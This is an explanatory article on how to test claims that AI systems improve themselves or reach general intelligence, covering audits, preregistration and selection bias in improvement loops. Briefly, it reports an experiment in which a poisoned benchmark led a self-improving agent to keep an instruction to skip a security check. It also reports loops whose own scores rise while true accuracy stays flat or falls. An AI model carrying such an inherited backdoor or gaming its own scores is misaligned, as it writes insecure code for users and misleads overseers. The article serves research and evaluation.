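# Testing claims that an AI system improved itself or reached general intelligence

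## What is being claimed, and what each claim must show

In recursive self-improvement, the improvements an AI system keeps help it make further improvements. Researchers already run small versions of this, in which a program built around a language model edits its own code, tests the edited copies and builds on those that work. Developers also make the broader claims that AI is speeding up AI research as a whole and that some system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people across most tasks. People often cite a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, as evidence for all of these claims, but it is directly relevant to very few of them.

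The idea of self-improvement is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) follows the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the present term and imagined a "seed AI" that would start the explosion. Good's conclusion holds for a machine that already outperforms people at machine design. It does not establish how large each successive gain would be, or whether a much weaker system could start the process.

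Jürgen Schmidhuber later gave the idea a strict form, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The systems researchers run today use tests instead of proofs, so how much anyone can conclude from these systems depends on the tests.

### An improvement loop, step by step

A hypothetical coding agent is built around a language model whose weights, the numbers learned in training, never change. The model runs inside a harness, the software that manages its tools, memory and steps. This harness contains a file viewer, an editor, a command for running tests and a page of instructions. The agent's job is to fix bugs, and its developers test it on a set of 100. Version 0 fixes 30. One round of improvement then goes as follows.

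1. The loop collects the logs of the agent's attempts. Many of the failures share a cause: the agent rewrote a whole file and damaged lines that had nothing to do with the bug.
2. An improver, the part of the system that proposes changes to it, reads the logs. In this example the improver is a separate set of instructions telling the same model to study the failures and edit the agent's code. It adds a tool that replaces one exact string and leaves the rest of the file alone.
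3. The loop runs the edited agent on the same 100 bugs, and the agent fixes 34. This score is the development signal, the feedback that the process uses to choose which changes to keep.
4. Since 34 is more than 30, the loop saves the edited code. The saved code is retained state, and the next round starts from it.

After ten rounds the agent fixes 48 of the 100 bugs.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide the cycle into the same four stages: diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. They call the process recursive when a system applies these stages to its own update mechanism and then reuses the revised mechanism.

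The Darwin Gödel Machine is a real loop of this kind. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) analyses it in detail. It starts with one coding agent, built on a frozen model, that has a command-line tool and an edit tool. In each of 80 iterations, the loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads its own benchmark logs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to produce a child. The loop tests the child and adds it to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. A child can therefore stay in the archive without beating its parent, and a mediocre agent may later have good descendants. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing only the relevant lines of a file and for replacing exact strings, and a routine that tries again when a patch is empty. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from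 GitHub, up from 20% for the first agent.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, and for the Darwin Gödel Machine the answer is fairly narrow. The agents changed their tools and their ways of working. People wrote the first agent, the archive procedure, the rule for choosing parents and the tests, and all of these stayed fixed during the run, as did the underlying model. Li and colleagues still count it as recursive self-design because it meets four conditions: someone can inspect and modify the target system, an AI-driven process proposes the changes, feedback determines which descendants survive, and the survivors can start later rounds. They do not require a system to rewrite its own weights, which seems reasonable because much of what a coding agent can do depends on its harness, but "self" then covers less than a casual reader would suppose.

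### What a loop can change

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a loop at round *t* by its retained system *S<sub>t</sub>*, its improver *I<sub>t</sub>* and the development judge *J<sub>t</sub>* that scores the candidates. This notation helps separate four kinds of change that "the system improved itself" can refer to.

Correcting one answer changes none of the three. The invented agent runs a test, sees its patch fail and writes a better one, but the agent itself is unchanged when it starts on the next bug.

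Keeping a change alters *S*. The string-replacement tool stays in the code and affects how the system works on every later bug. Bad changes persist in the same way. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which tasks in a tampered benchmark led an improver to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

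Changing the improver alters *I*. Suppose that in round six the loop rewrites the improver's instructions so that it sorts failures by cause before proposing anything. This changes the improver but doesn't show that it is better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this kind of change happens together with the previous one because each agent edits itself. A new editing tool alters both how the agent fixes bugs and how it makes its successor.

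Changing the evaluator changes *J*. If round eight drops the slowest tests from the 100 bugs, the score may rise because the evaluation got easier. Scores from before and after that round are not comparable, so a curve through both has no clear meaning.

### The score that steers and the score that checks

The loop optimizes its development signal, which can diverge from what its makers wanted. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model was trained against its own judge. The judge accepted a growing share of the outputs while accuracy, measured by exact match with hidden answers, stayed flat. They also cite a robotics study whose loop repeatedly accepted changes to the robot's skills because the changes passed their tests, though the robot never completed the target task. Pu and colleagues point to a case in which the scores used for acceptance rose while correctness, judged from outside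 the loop, fell.

An audit measures the claimed improvement and plays no part in choosing the changes. For the coding agent, the audit could use 100 new bugs that nobody touched until the loop had finished. Suppose version 0 fixes 31 of them and the final version fixes 42. The audit score rose by 11, while the development signal rose by 18. Some of the difference of 7 may be noise, and some probably comes from choosing changes that happened to suit the original bugs.

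An audit needs an independent grader as well as fresh tasks. If a language model graded the patches during development and tended to score long ones higher, it will do the same when it grades the fresh bugs. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for held-out tasks, meaning tasks never used to select changes, checkpoints or settings, and for a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the one used in development.

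### Five claims about self-improvement

A product claim is about the system that an improvement process produces. A process claim is about the process itself, such as whether its gains accumulate, whether they recur, or whether the improver has become better. Chen and colleagues distinguish one product claim and four process claims, shown below for the coding example.

| Claim | What would make it true | What to look for in the example |
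|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one in an audit, with the same evaluation budget for both | Version 0 fixes 31 fresh bugs, the final version 42 |
| Accumulating gains | The audited score rises across the retained rounds | Several saved versions, all tried on one fixed set of fresh bugs, do better the later they come |
| Repeatable gains | The whole loop, run again from the same start, produces audited gains again | Five separate runs from version 0 show a gain, with the spread between runs reported |
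| Better improver | When an earlier and a later improver begin with the same system and spend equal budgets, the later one's successors do better in an audit | The original improver and the round-ten improver each work on version 0 for ten rounds, and the round-ten improver's agent fixes more fresh bugs |
| Compounding | The advantage of later improvers over earlier ones grows over a stated horizon | Such comparisons, repeated at later and later rounds, show a widening advantage, with the total cost reported |

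The audited rise from 31 to 42 supports the claim of a better product, but every other claim in the table could still be false. The whole gain might have come in round one, with no improvement in the next nine. The run might have been lucky, and four reruns might each have ended at 31. Retesting the finished agent would not reveal this, because it measures how consistently that agent performs, not how often the loop produces such an agent. The improver may also have been the same fixed set of instructions throughout.

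Examining the run more closely usually can't settle whether the improver got better. Suppose the improver raised the agent's score by four bugs in round one and by one bug in round ten. It may have got worse, or it may have become more skilled while the easy bugs ran out. Growing gains are just as ambiguous, since an unchanged improver may reach a version of the agent that happens to be easy to improve. The improver and the agent change together, and the run shows each version of the improver only with the agent it worked on at the time. A same-start comparison separates the two changes by giving an earlier and a later improver identical starting agents and equal budgets.

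*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the difference in symbols. Write *J(L)* for the measured performance of a system *L* (this *J* is a score, not the judge above). A better system *L′* is one for which

*J(L′) > J(L)*.

Now let *P* and *P′* be two improvement procedures, and *L*<sub>0</sub> a starting system that both receive, along with the same resources. A better procedure *P′* is one for which

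*J(P′(L*<sub>0</sub>*)) > J(P(L*<sub>0</sub>*))*.

Before-and-after scores establish the first inequality. The second requires a separate experiment beyond the original run, which researchers rarely do. Chen and colleagues found such a comparison, with matched budgets, in only 4 of 26 studies claiming a better improver.

Some of the five claims can be true even when an earlier one is false. Reruns may reliably end in a gain even if the score rises and falls from round to round, and a later improver may beat an earlier one even if the original run stalled. A loop whose improver never changes can deliver a better product, accumulating gains and repeatable gains, and many useful systems work this way. Researchers who claim only a better product need evidence only for that, but they overclaim if they describe the product as proof of recursion.

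### Faster research and general intelligence

When a laboratory reports that AI speeds up its research, it makes a claim about the whole organisation, including its staff, computers and AI tools. Testing the claim means comparing the pace of the research with the pace it would have had without the AI, and ruling out other causes such as more computing power. The claim can be true even if no system has changed itself, for example if engineers finish experiments sooner because a model writes their scripts. Conversely, the invented coding agent could improve for ten rounds without speeding up anyone's research.

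An AGI claim is about what a system can do at a given moment, regardless of how it gained its abilities. A model designed and trained entirely by people could therefore qualify, and self-improvement at one narrow task would not be enough. The claim must start with a definition of AGI. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it spread beyond the technical literature.

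Developers made all these kinds of claims in 2026, sometimes side by side. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, though it reported that AI was already speeding up its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls well short of that definition because people built and set the limits of its self-improvement loop, but it is a leading example under the broader definition that many researchers use. People can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement exists.

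In November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that the company had already crossed it. She relied on an investigation by her colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which put Anthropic's pace of development at around twice that of a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say exactly how much. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron*, worries that the public argument has lost its focus. The employee argues that using AI to improve AI is a long-standing practice, and that the danger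 lies in letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. METR's estimate of speed doesn't show that this has happened, because a company could double its speed with its researchers still in charge.

OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra in September as the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, went further on 22 November, declaring that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that Musk had neither named the model he meant nor offered specific evidence, which left outsiders with nothing to test.

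## Fixing the claim and the test before the run

Preregistration means publishing a dated record of the claim, the test and the decision rule before seeing the results. In the coding example, the developers might have tried three sets of bugs and several rounds, then reported the combination that looked best. A reader can't rule this out from the audited rise from 31 to 42 bugs, but a dated plan would let them check whether the developers had always meant to test the round-ten agent on those 100 bugs.

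Researchers write the plan, deposit it in a registry that records the date, run the experiment, report every planned result and label everything else as exploratory. Medicine has long required this for clinical trials. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recounts how psychology adopted the practice later, after a crisis over whether published findings could be replicated. A large project in 2015 repeated published psychology experiments, and only 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals.

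### The two faults

The first fault is inventing the hypothesis after seeing the results, which methodologists call HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). Suppose the coding agent's total score doesn't change, but it fixes six more database bugs than before. Its developers could write a paper about self-improvement on database code. But with a dozen categories of bug, scores in one or two will usually rise by chance, and the developers can't test the idea on the same data that suggested it.

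The second is choosing among many possible analyses. The developers must decide whether a timeout counts as a failure, how many attempts each bug gets and which round to report. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they give the developers many chances of a good result. If the agent has not improved at all, and each of *k* independent analyses has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

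1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>,

which is 5% for one analysis and 64% for twenty. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is usually lower than this, but it still grows with every extra analysis.

Vaccaro simulated the problem by testing whether an initial number pulls a language model's later estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked a combination to support almost any conclusion. Preregistration limits both faults, a point Vaccaro takes from earlier methodologists, including Nosek and colleagues in *The Preregistration Revolution* (2018).

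### What to write down, and why

The plan starts with the construct (the property the researchers want to measure) and the tasks that stand for it. Chen and colleagues describe a "scope gap" in which a study makes a claim about open-ended domains but tests it only on tasks that a program can check. Writing the construct and tasks side by side makes such a gap easy to see and requires the researchers to decide what counts as improvement. *Pre-Registered Genesis Accounting for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that an early version of its system ran for 139 iterations and produced things that looked like progress without any real change. The researchers therefore committed their criteria to code before counting anything, and kept mechanisms the system had written itself separate from other gains.

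The next step is to define the quantity to be estimated. "The gain" could mean the average gain over all runs of the loop or the gain of the best run, and these can differ a great deal.

The starting system needs an exact description that covers the model version, code, prompts and settings. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro also asks for the date of access. The comparison also needs to be chosen carefully before the run. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) searched for better harnesses around a fixed model on questions about ageing biology. Two of the harnesses they found raised accuracy from 20% to about 54%, but a baseline that always gave the same answer also scored 54%. Their plan compared the harnesses only with the model's starting setting, so the comparison with this baseline could only be descriptive. They made it a formal hypothesis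 in their next study.

Fixing the budget, the number of runs and the stopping rule together before the run keeps researchers from adding runs until they get a lucky result. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) planned four runs of one experiment, got unclear results, and added four more. The pooled results passed the usual threshold for significance, but Hu and Tang labelled them exploratory because they had decided to add runs after seeing the first four. The number of runs a study needs depends on how much the runs vary, which a pilot can estimate.

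A plan must also name the checkpoint, or saved version of the system, whose score the researchers will report. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) ran many variants of a 20-round loop, and the final system scored on average 3.0 points below the best round. One variant peaked at 87.5% and finished at 78.5%, below the 79.5% that the system scored with no learning. Reporting the peak would have shown an eight-point gain for a run that ended with a one-point loss.

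Finally, the researchers state what result would count as failure and how they will log deviations from the plan. A useful log entry gives the date, the change, the reason and which results people had already seen. A deviation can limit what a study can claim. In the last of their four studies, Xu and Chen forgot to commit a set of hashes, short fingerprints that show whether a file has changed, before the first planned model call, so they treated every result of that study as descriptive only. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) registered its hypotheses but never completed the freeze that its own registration document required, so it called its measurements exploratory. Both decisions are reasonable, even if they look strict, because a reader can't check a freeze that never took place.

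### When the system changes itself

In most experiments, the thing under test stays as the plan describes it. The developers of a self-improving agent can't describe the final system in advance, but they can describe the procedure that produces it: which parts the loop may and may not edit, and the rule for keeping an edit.

The evaluator is the most important part to keep out of the loop's reach. Chen and Feng gave their loop no write access to the model's weights, the official system prompt, the scoring code or any of the evaluation sets. This prevents tampering but not mistakes. A five-character bug in the scorer made every proposed change pass for a batch of runs, and nobody noticed for a day. Chen and Feng have since added a check that marks a round's test as unreliable if the unchanged detector reproduces less than 70% of the answers it is known to have got right.

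The plan must also name who may authorise a change. Some loops accept changes automatically under a fixed rule, and others wait for a person to approve them. Either can work, but the person must not see the audit scores, because approving changes after seeing them makes the audit part of the development signal.

### A model preregistration

For the invented coding agent, a short plan could look like this.

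| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ten rounds of the loop, starting from version 0, repeatedly produce an agent that fixes more new bugs than version 0. We make no claim about a better improver. |
| Construct and tasks | Fixing bugs in unfamiliar Python libraries, measured on 100 audit bugs on which nobody has run any version of the agent. We deposit a hash of the list. |
| Quantity | *G*, the average over all runs of the audit bugs fixed by the round-ten agent minus those fixed by version 0. |
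| Starting system | Version 0 at a named code commit, with a named model version and fixed settings. |
| Comparison runs | Version 0 itself. As a secondary comparison, five loops whose improver can't see the failure logs. |
| Budget | Ten rounds and the same limit on model use for every run. Each agent gets one attempt per audit bug. |
| Runs and stopping | Five runs, all to round ten. We add none after opening the audit. We restart a run only after a hardware fault. |
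| Checkpoint | The round-ten agent, even if an earlier one scored higher in development. |
| What may change | The agent's tools and instructions. The model, the improver, the development bugs and the scoring code stay frozen. |
| Authority | The loop keeps an edit if the development score rises. Only a named engineer outside the team may change a frozen part, and we then report that run as exploratory. |
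| Success and failure | The claim succeeds if *G* is at least 5 and its 95% confidence interval lies above 0. Any other result is a failure. |
| Deviations and pilots | A dated public log. We ran three pilot loops on the development bugs and none on the audit bugs. |

Suppose the five final agents fix 42, 39, 31, 44 and 36 audit bugs, against 31 for version 0. The gains are 11, 8, 0, 13 and 5, so *G* is 7.4. Their standard deviation *s* is 5.1, and the interval for *n* = 5 runs is

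*G* ± 2.78 × *s*/√*n*,

or roughly 1 to 14. The claim succeeds, though the interval covers only the luck of the runs and not the luck of which 100 bugs the developers picked.

Without the plan, the developers could have reported only the best run and claimed a gain of 13. They could also have dropped the third run as a technical failure, because it broke one of its own tools early on, and reported 9.25. But any damage the loop does to its own tools is part of what they set out to measure, and the rule about hardware faults keeps that run in the results.

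### Experiments that fixed their plans

MedForge-RSI tested a self-improving detector of faked medical scans, a vision-language model with frozen weights. In each of 20 rounds, the detector studied its errors on 40 new labelled images, then wrote notes and image-analysis tools to use later. The loop kept a change only if it caused no net loss of correct answers on those images and a loss of at most one on 100 separate validation images.

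Chen and Feng compared 49 configurations of this loop in four batches that they describe as pre-registered. The best single result on the main test set was 87.0%. When they repeated that configuration on two new streams of images, it scored 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs averaged 79.3%, practically the same as the detector with no learning, which scored 79.5%. Another configuration, which merged three separate reviews of the errors, scored 86.5% and then 81.5%, an average gain of 4.5 points over that detector. This result is more encouraging, but it rests on two runs.

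Chen and Feng use "pre-registered" to mean less than it does in the model plan. They describe a registry of configurations released with their code, not a dated public plan with one main hypothesis. Their third batch retested the mechanisms that had looked promising, most of them on top of the configuration that had scored 87.0%, so much of the later work was measured against a lucky run. Their estimate that the acceptance test adds 17.5 points also relies on that run, which they compared with one made while the scorer was broken. With the three-run average instead, the difference is about 10 points. The study is a preprint, and the run testing its recommended combination of mechanisms was unfinished when they submitted it. Its most valuable result is the failed repeat, which they reported in full.

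The preprint *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026) describes a seven-cycle experiment with a small preregistration in each cycle. An AI coding agent looked for one fault in the software around it. Before building a fix, it recorded the hypothesis, the expected effects, the results that would refute the hypothesis, the conditions for undoing the change and a resource limit. It then tested the fix in isolation, and a person decided whether to adopt it. Four cycles led to adopted changes, one failed and the last two found nothing worth changing. The failure came from an integrity check that treated files as permanent when they were supposed to change. The author corrected the check for later cycles but left the cycle on record as a failure.

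This preprint is a good model of record-keeping but weak evidence of improvement. One person designed the rules, ran the experiment and approved every change, and nobody has peer-reviewed the work. The adopted changes were all new checks on files and records, and the experiment had no common score from before and after them, so it can't show that the system got better at any outside task.

Hu and Tang's main study is the strongest of the group. Small language models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds. The researchers fixed five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first of 336 runs, but archived the analysis script only after 16 of them had finished. Pilot runs had suggested that a loop choosing its changes on only 16 examples could make a system worse. That loss did not reappear in the planned runs, where the systems ended 0.6 points below their start, well within the noise.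 The researchers had hoped that two stricter rules for accepting changes would help, but the rules did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. The planned runs did confirm, in three of four settings, that a loop's own scores overstate its progress less when it selects on more examples.

A result that passes a preregistered test may still fail to replicate. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) describes six planned comparisons of ways to help AI agents allocate a limited number of measurements. One passed, with an improvement of 0.070 in the quality of the agent's final choice. In a second preregistered test with 120 new random seeds, the improvement was 0.008, with an interval that included zero.

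Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, tested a writing tool that does not improve itself, but their study shows how planning the analysis in advance can keep hopeful authors from claiming too much. Adding a brand profile raised a consistency score by 0.16 on a five-point scale, with a *p*-value of 0.031, the probability of a difference at least that large if the profile had no effect. That would pass the usual limit of 0.05 if it were the only test. But they had planned four tests and a correction that multiplies the smallest *p*-value by four, which gave 0.122, and none of their four hypotheses passed. They reported this even though they work for the company that makes the tool. They also ruled that nobody could tune a later version on the same dataset and then present that dataset again as independent evidence. Developers of self-improving systems should adopt the same rule.

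### Objections

Preregistration leaves researchers free to explore as long as they label the exploration. This addresses some researchers' objection that exploration can't be planned and that surprising behaviour is often the most interesting part of the work. Vaccaro also allows staged plans, in which researchers state in advance how an early result will shape the next step. Hu and Tang explored first and then tested their ideas on new data, which ruled out one false lead.

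Benchmarks can also go out of date during a study. If the coding agent starts solving nearly every bug, the test can no longer measure improvement. A plan can include a rule for this. One of Vaccaro's examples brings in harder tasks from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Models go out of date too, and Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) make use of this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. In their method, researchers fix the whole experiment, define which future models qualify, and run the test on the first one released afterwards, so they can't tune the experiment to the model. They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. Seven experimental set-ups had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of those did not produce one on the new model. The trial was small and did not involve self-improving systems. For a self-improvement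 loop, the same approach would mean fixing the procedure now and running it around the next eligible model.

The hardest objection is that a company could register ten plans privately and publish only the one that worked. A hash proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but it doesn't reveal the other nine. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried, but concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie. The best protection is to publish the plan before the run. A company that must keep its plan confidential can file it with an outside body that counts the company's registrations and later publishes the total. Without that count, readers should treat a privately registered success as exploratory.

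## Keeping the final test apart from the search for improvements

A preregistered plan stops researchers from picking a flattering result afterwards, but a self-improvement loop also picks results while it runs. In every round it scores new versions of the system and keeps one that scores higher. Every score depends partly on luck, so the loop keeps lucky versions along with good ones, and its scores rise whether or not the system has improved.

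### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues work out how much false progress this produces. They imagine a loop with a useless improver. It makes *N* proposals, and each of them performs exactly as well as the starting system. The development score of a version *c* is

*r(c) = u(c) + e(c)*,

where *u* is its true performance and *e* is the error, which comes from the particular tasks in the set and from chance in the system's answers. Here *u* is the same for every version, so the scores differ only because of *e*. The loop accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the version the loop currently holds.

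By the time it has scored proposal number *i*, the loop has seen *i* + 1 versions, including the starting one. It accepts this proposal only if its error is the largest so far. If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the *i* + 1 versions is equally likely to have the largest, so the chance of acceptance is 1/(*i* + 1). That is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/3 for the second, and so on. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

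1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1),

or the sum of 1/*i* for *i* from 2 to *N* + 1. This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. A log showing four accepted changes in 99 attempts is about what a useless improver would produce.

The size of the false gain follows from the same argument. The final version has the largest of *N* + 1 errors, while the starting version had an ordinary one that averages zero. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the expected gain is

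*σ* × *m*<sub>*N*+1</sub>,

where *m<sub>n</sub>* is the expected value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws it is 2.51. On a benchmark of 200 tasks where every version truly solves half, the standard error of a score is

*σ* = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points, so the expected false gain is 2.51 × 3.5, about 9 points. The developers would see a rise from about 50% to 59% with no improvement at all. The false gain depends on how many candidates the loop scores, not on how many rounds it runs, so ten candidates in each of ten rounds inflate the score as much as one candidate in each of a hundred.

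### When the errors are correlated

Most loops give every version the same tasks, and the versions share most of their code, so they tend to succeed and fail together. Assuming independent errors would be realistic if each version had its own random sample of 200 tasks. Only tasks that some versions solve and others don't can affect which version wins, so an easy set of tasks that raises all the scores equally has no effect on the result.

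Suppose any two versions disagree on 10% of the tasks. Independent versions at 50% accuracy would disagree on half. The part of the error that differs between versions then has a standard deviation of √(0.05/200), or about 1.6 points instead of 3.5. The expected false gain falls from 9 points to about 4. The loop still accepts about four useless changes, or slightly fewer because of ties. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all the scores are equal and the loop accepts no useless changes.

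Chen and colleagues therefore offer their result as a reference point, not a bound on what real loops do. Real improvers also adapt their proposals to earlier results, and many of their proposals make the system worse. Hu and Tang checked every candidate in some of their runs against 600 held-out examples. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites, depending on the setting, beat the version they would have replaced.

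Harmful proposals make the log more misleading. If a change truly lowers accuracy by one standard error of the measured difference, the loop will still accept it about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured effect exceeds the true one by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the log records the one-standard-error loss as a gain of about half a standard error.

### How large the effect is in practice

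In Hu and Tang's planned runs, loops that used 16 examples to choose changes ended up scoring 13 to 20 points higher on those examples than on held-out ones. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, an existing tool that evolves prompts, with 16 validation examples. On a task of sorting questions by type, GEPA's validation score rose by 38.8 points and its held-out accuracy by 19.2. On a task of classifying bank customers' queries, they rose by 18.8 and 1.2 points. A rise in the validation score can therefore include a false gain even when the real gain is large, and readers cannot tell from the validation score alone how much of the rise is real. These figures concern the scores GEPA uses internally, not its published results, which come from separate test sets.

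Choosing among a few candidates is enough to produce some of this bias. In a small diagnostic experiment, *Third Eye* (2026) found an overstatement of 2.09 points with three candidates and none with one candidate, because there was nothing to choose between.

Retesting the best candidates with new random seeds is a simple way to check whether luck in the system's answers raised their scores. Chen and colleagues report such a retest for Athanor, a system that carries out research on training language models. For 19 of 23 best candidates, the first score was higher than the average of the later evaluations. Without selection, about half would have been higher, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Checking whether the candidates also benefited from a lucky choice of tasks requires testing them on new tasks.

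### Held-out tasks and a fixed checkpoint

The most direct remedy is to audit the final version on held-out tasks. In the useless loop, the expected gain there is zero, provided the audit's errors average to zero for whichever version the loop selects. Running the same loop with shuffled feedback, as a null control, would measure the false gain.

Even a small audit helps. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 unused examples. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection examples uses to score its candidates. The audit removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But 5.7 points is as large as a typical gain in their experiments, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred examples.

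The same limit applies to the invented coding agent, whose audit score rose from 31 to 42 on 100 new bugs. Suppose the final version fixes 18 bugs that version 0 missed and fails on 7 that version 0 fixed. The net gain is 11 bugs, with a standard error of about 5. The audit is unbiased and supports a real improvement, but the size of that improvement is still very uncertain.

An audit stays unbiased only if the developers choose which version to test before it begins. Suppose they instead audit ten saved versions on 100 bugs, each with a true fix rate of 40%, and report the best score. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 bugs, and the largest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so with independent errors the best version would appear to fix between 47 and 48 bugs. Other loops besides MedForge-RSI have ended below their peak. Chen and colleagues cite RSIBench-Data,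 a benchmark for agents that improve training data, in which 78% of the searches that continued past their best score finished with a lower one.

The plan can specify the version from the last round or the one with the highest score on a separate validation set. The developers can still audit all ten versions to see whether gains accumulated, but the headline figure must come from the version specified in the plan.

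### Using a test set more than once

New tasks are expensive to create, so developers often test many versions on the same set. Each score they act on carries some information about the set into the next version. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from two more familiar ones, choosing the best of several candidates and running many tests. The usual corrections for multiple tests handle the familiar problems, but they assume that nobody designed a candidate in response to earlier results on the same test set. A self-improvement loop breaks this assumption because it uses those results to design the next candidate.

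Limiting what each test reveals can make a test set last longer. Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. It returns the development score when that score roughly agrees with the held-out score, and otherwise returns the held-out score with some random noise added. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in the same year for competition leaderboards, publishes a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. If someone submits fifty slight variations and only one clears that margin, the other forty-nine reveal almost nothing about the test set.

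Reusing a test has often led to less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found this for ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The theory covers a searcher who exploits every score as fully as possible, and most competitors do far less. But this record is only partly reassuring, because an automated loop can submit far more entries than a person.

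Sun and colleagues ran an improvement loop for 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates in each, all scored on the same 2,000 examples. When the loop simply kept the best scorer, the measured final gain was only 0.43 points above the real gain of 7.04. But across 30 runs, 75 of the roughly 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. Reusing a set of thousands of examples may therefore do little to distort a claim about the final product, while making the list of accepted changes unreliable. Hu and Tang found that with 16 examples, the claim about the final product is badly distorted too.

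### Promotion rules with an error guarantee

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE, a rule for accepting changes, to guarantee that each accepted change is a real improvement. The rule requires that the evaluation set played no part in building the starting system, the development data or the proposer. It also requires that, after each round, the proposer learns only whether REUSE accepted a candidate and which one, with no scores or failure logs. The proposer can then adapt to the evaluation set only through the sequence of decisions. There are finitely many possible sequences up to any round, so the rule can allow for all of them.

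REUSE compares a candidate with the current version using the tasks on which their results differ. If there are *M* such tasks and the candidate wins *n*<sub>+</sub> of them, the *p*-value is the chance of at least *n*<sub>+</sub> heads in *M* fair coin tosses. The 18 wins and 7 losses in the coding audit would give a *p*-value of 0.022, which is good evidence if it is the only test.

REUSE sets a much stricter limit because it makes many comparisons. Let *α* be the acceptable chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run, *K* the number of candidates per round, and *p* the number of changes accepted before round *t*. Each comparison then gets an error allowance of

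*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *C*(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*<sup>*p*+1</sup>].

The term *C*(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to place *p* acceptances among the earlier rounds. The power of *K* counts the ways to choose the winning candidate each time and the one now under test. The remaining factors spread the allowance over rounds and acceptances so that the total never exceeds *α*. If the conditions hold and *α* is 0.05, there is at least a 95% probability that all the accepted changes in the run are real improvements.

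This rule requires a lot of evidence in the coding example, where the improver makes one proposal per round. Suppose half of each allowance goes to the coin-toss test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain, which REUSE also calculates. A candidate with no losses then needs at least 8 wins in round one and 23 in round ten, after three accepted changes. A useful tool that fixes four more bugs would never pass, so 100 bugs are far too few for this rule. The invented loop also breaks the second condition, since its improver reads the failure logs from the same bugs. It would need a separate set of bugs for REUSE.

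Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a problem with plenty of data. A small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies land by type of forest cover, and the researchers used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each accepted change had really helped. The table compares REUSE with some alternatives over 30 runs. Gains are in percentage points, and the columns on accepted changes refer to the smaller evaluation set.

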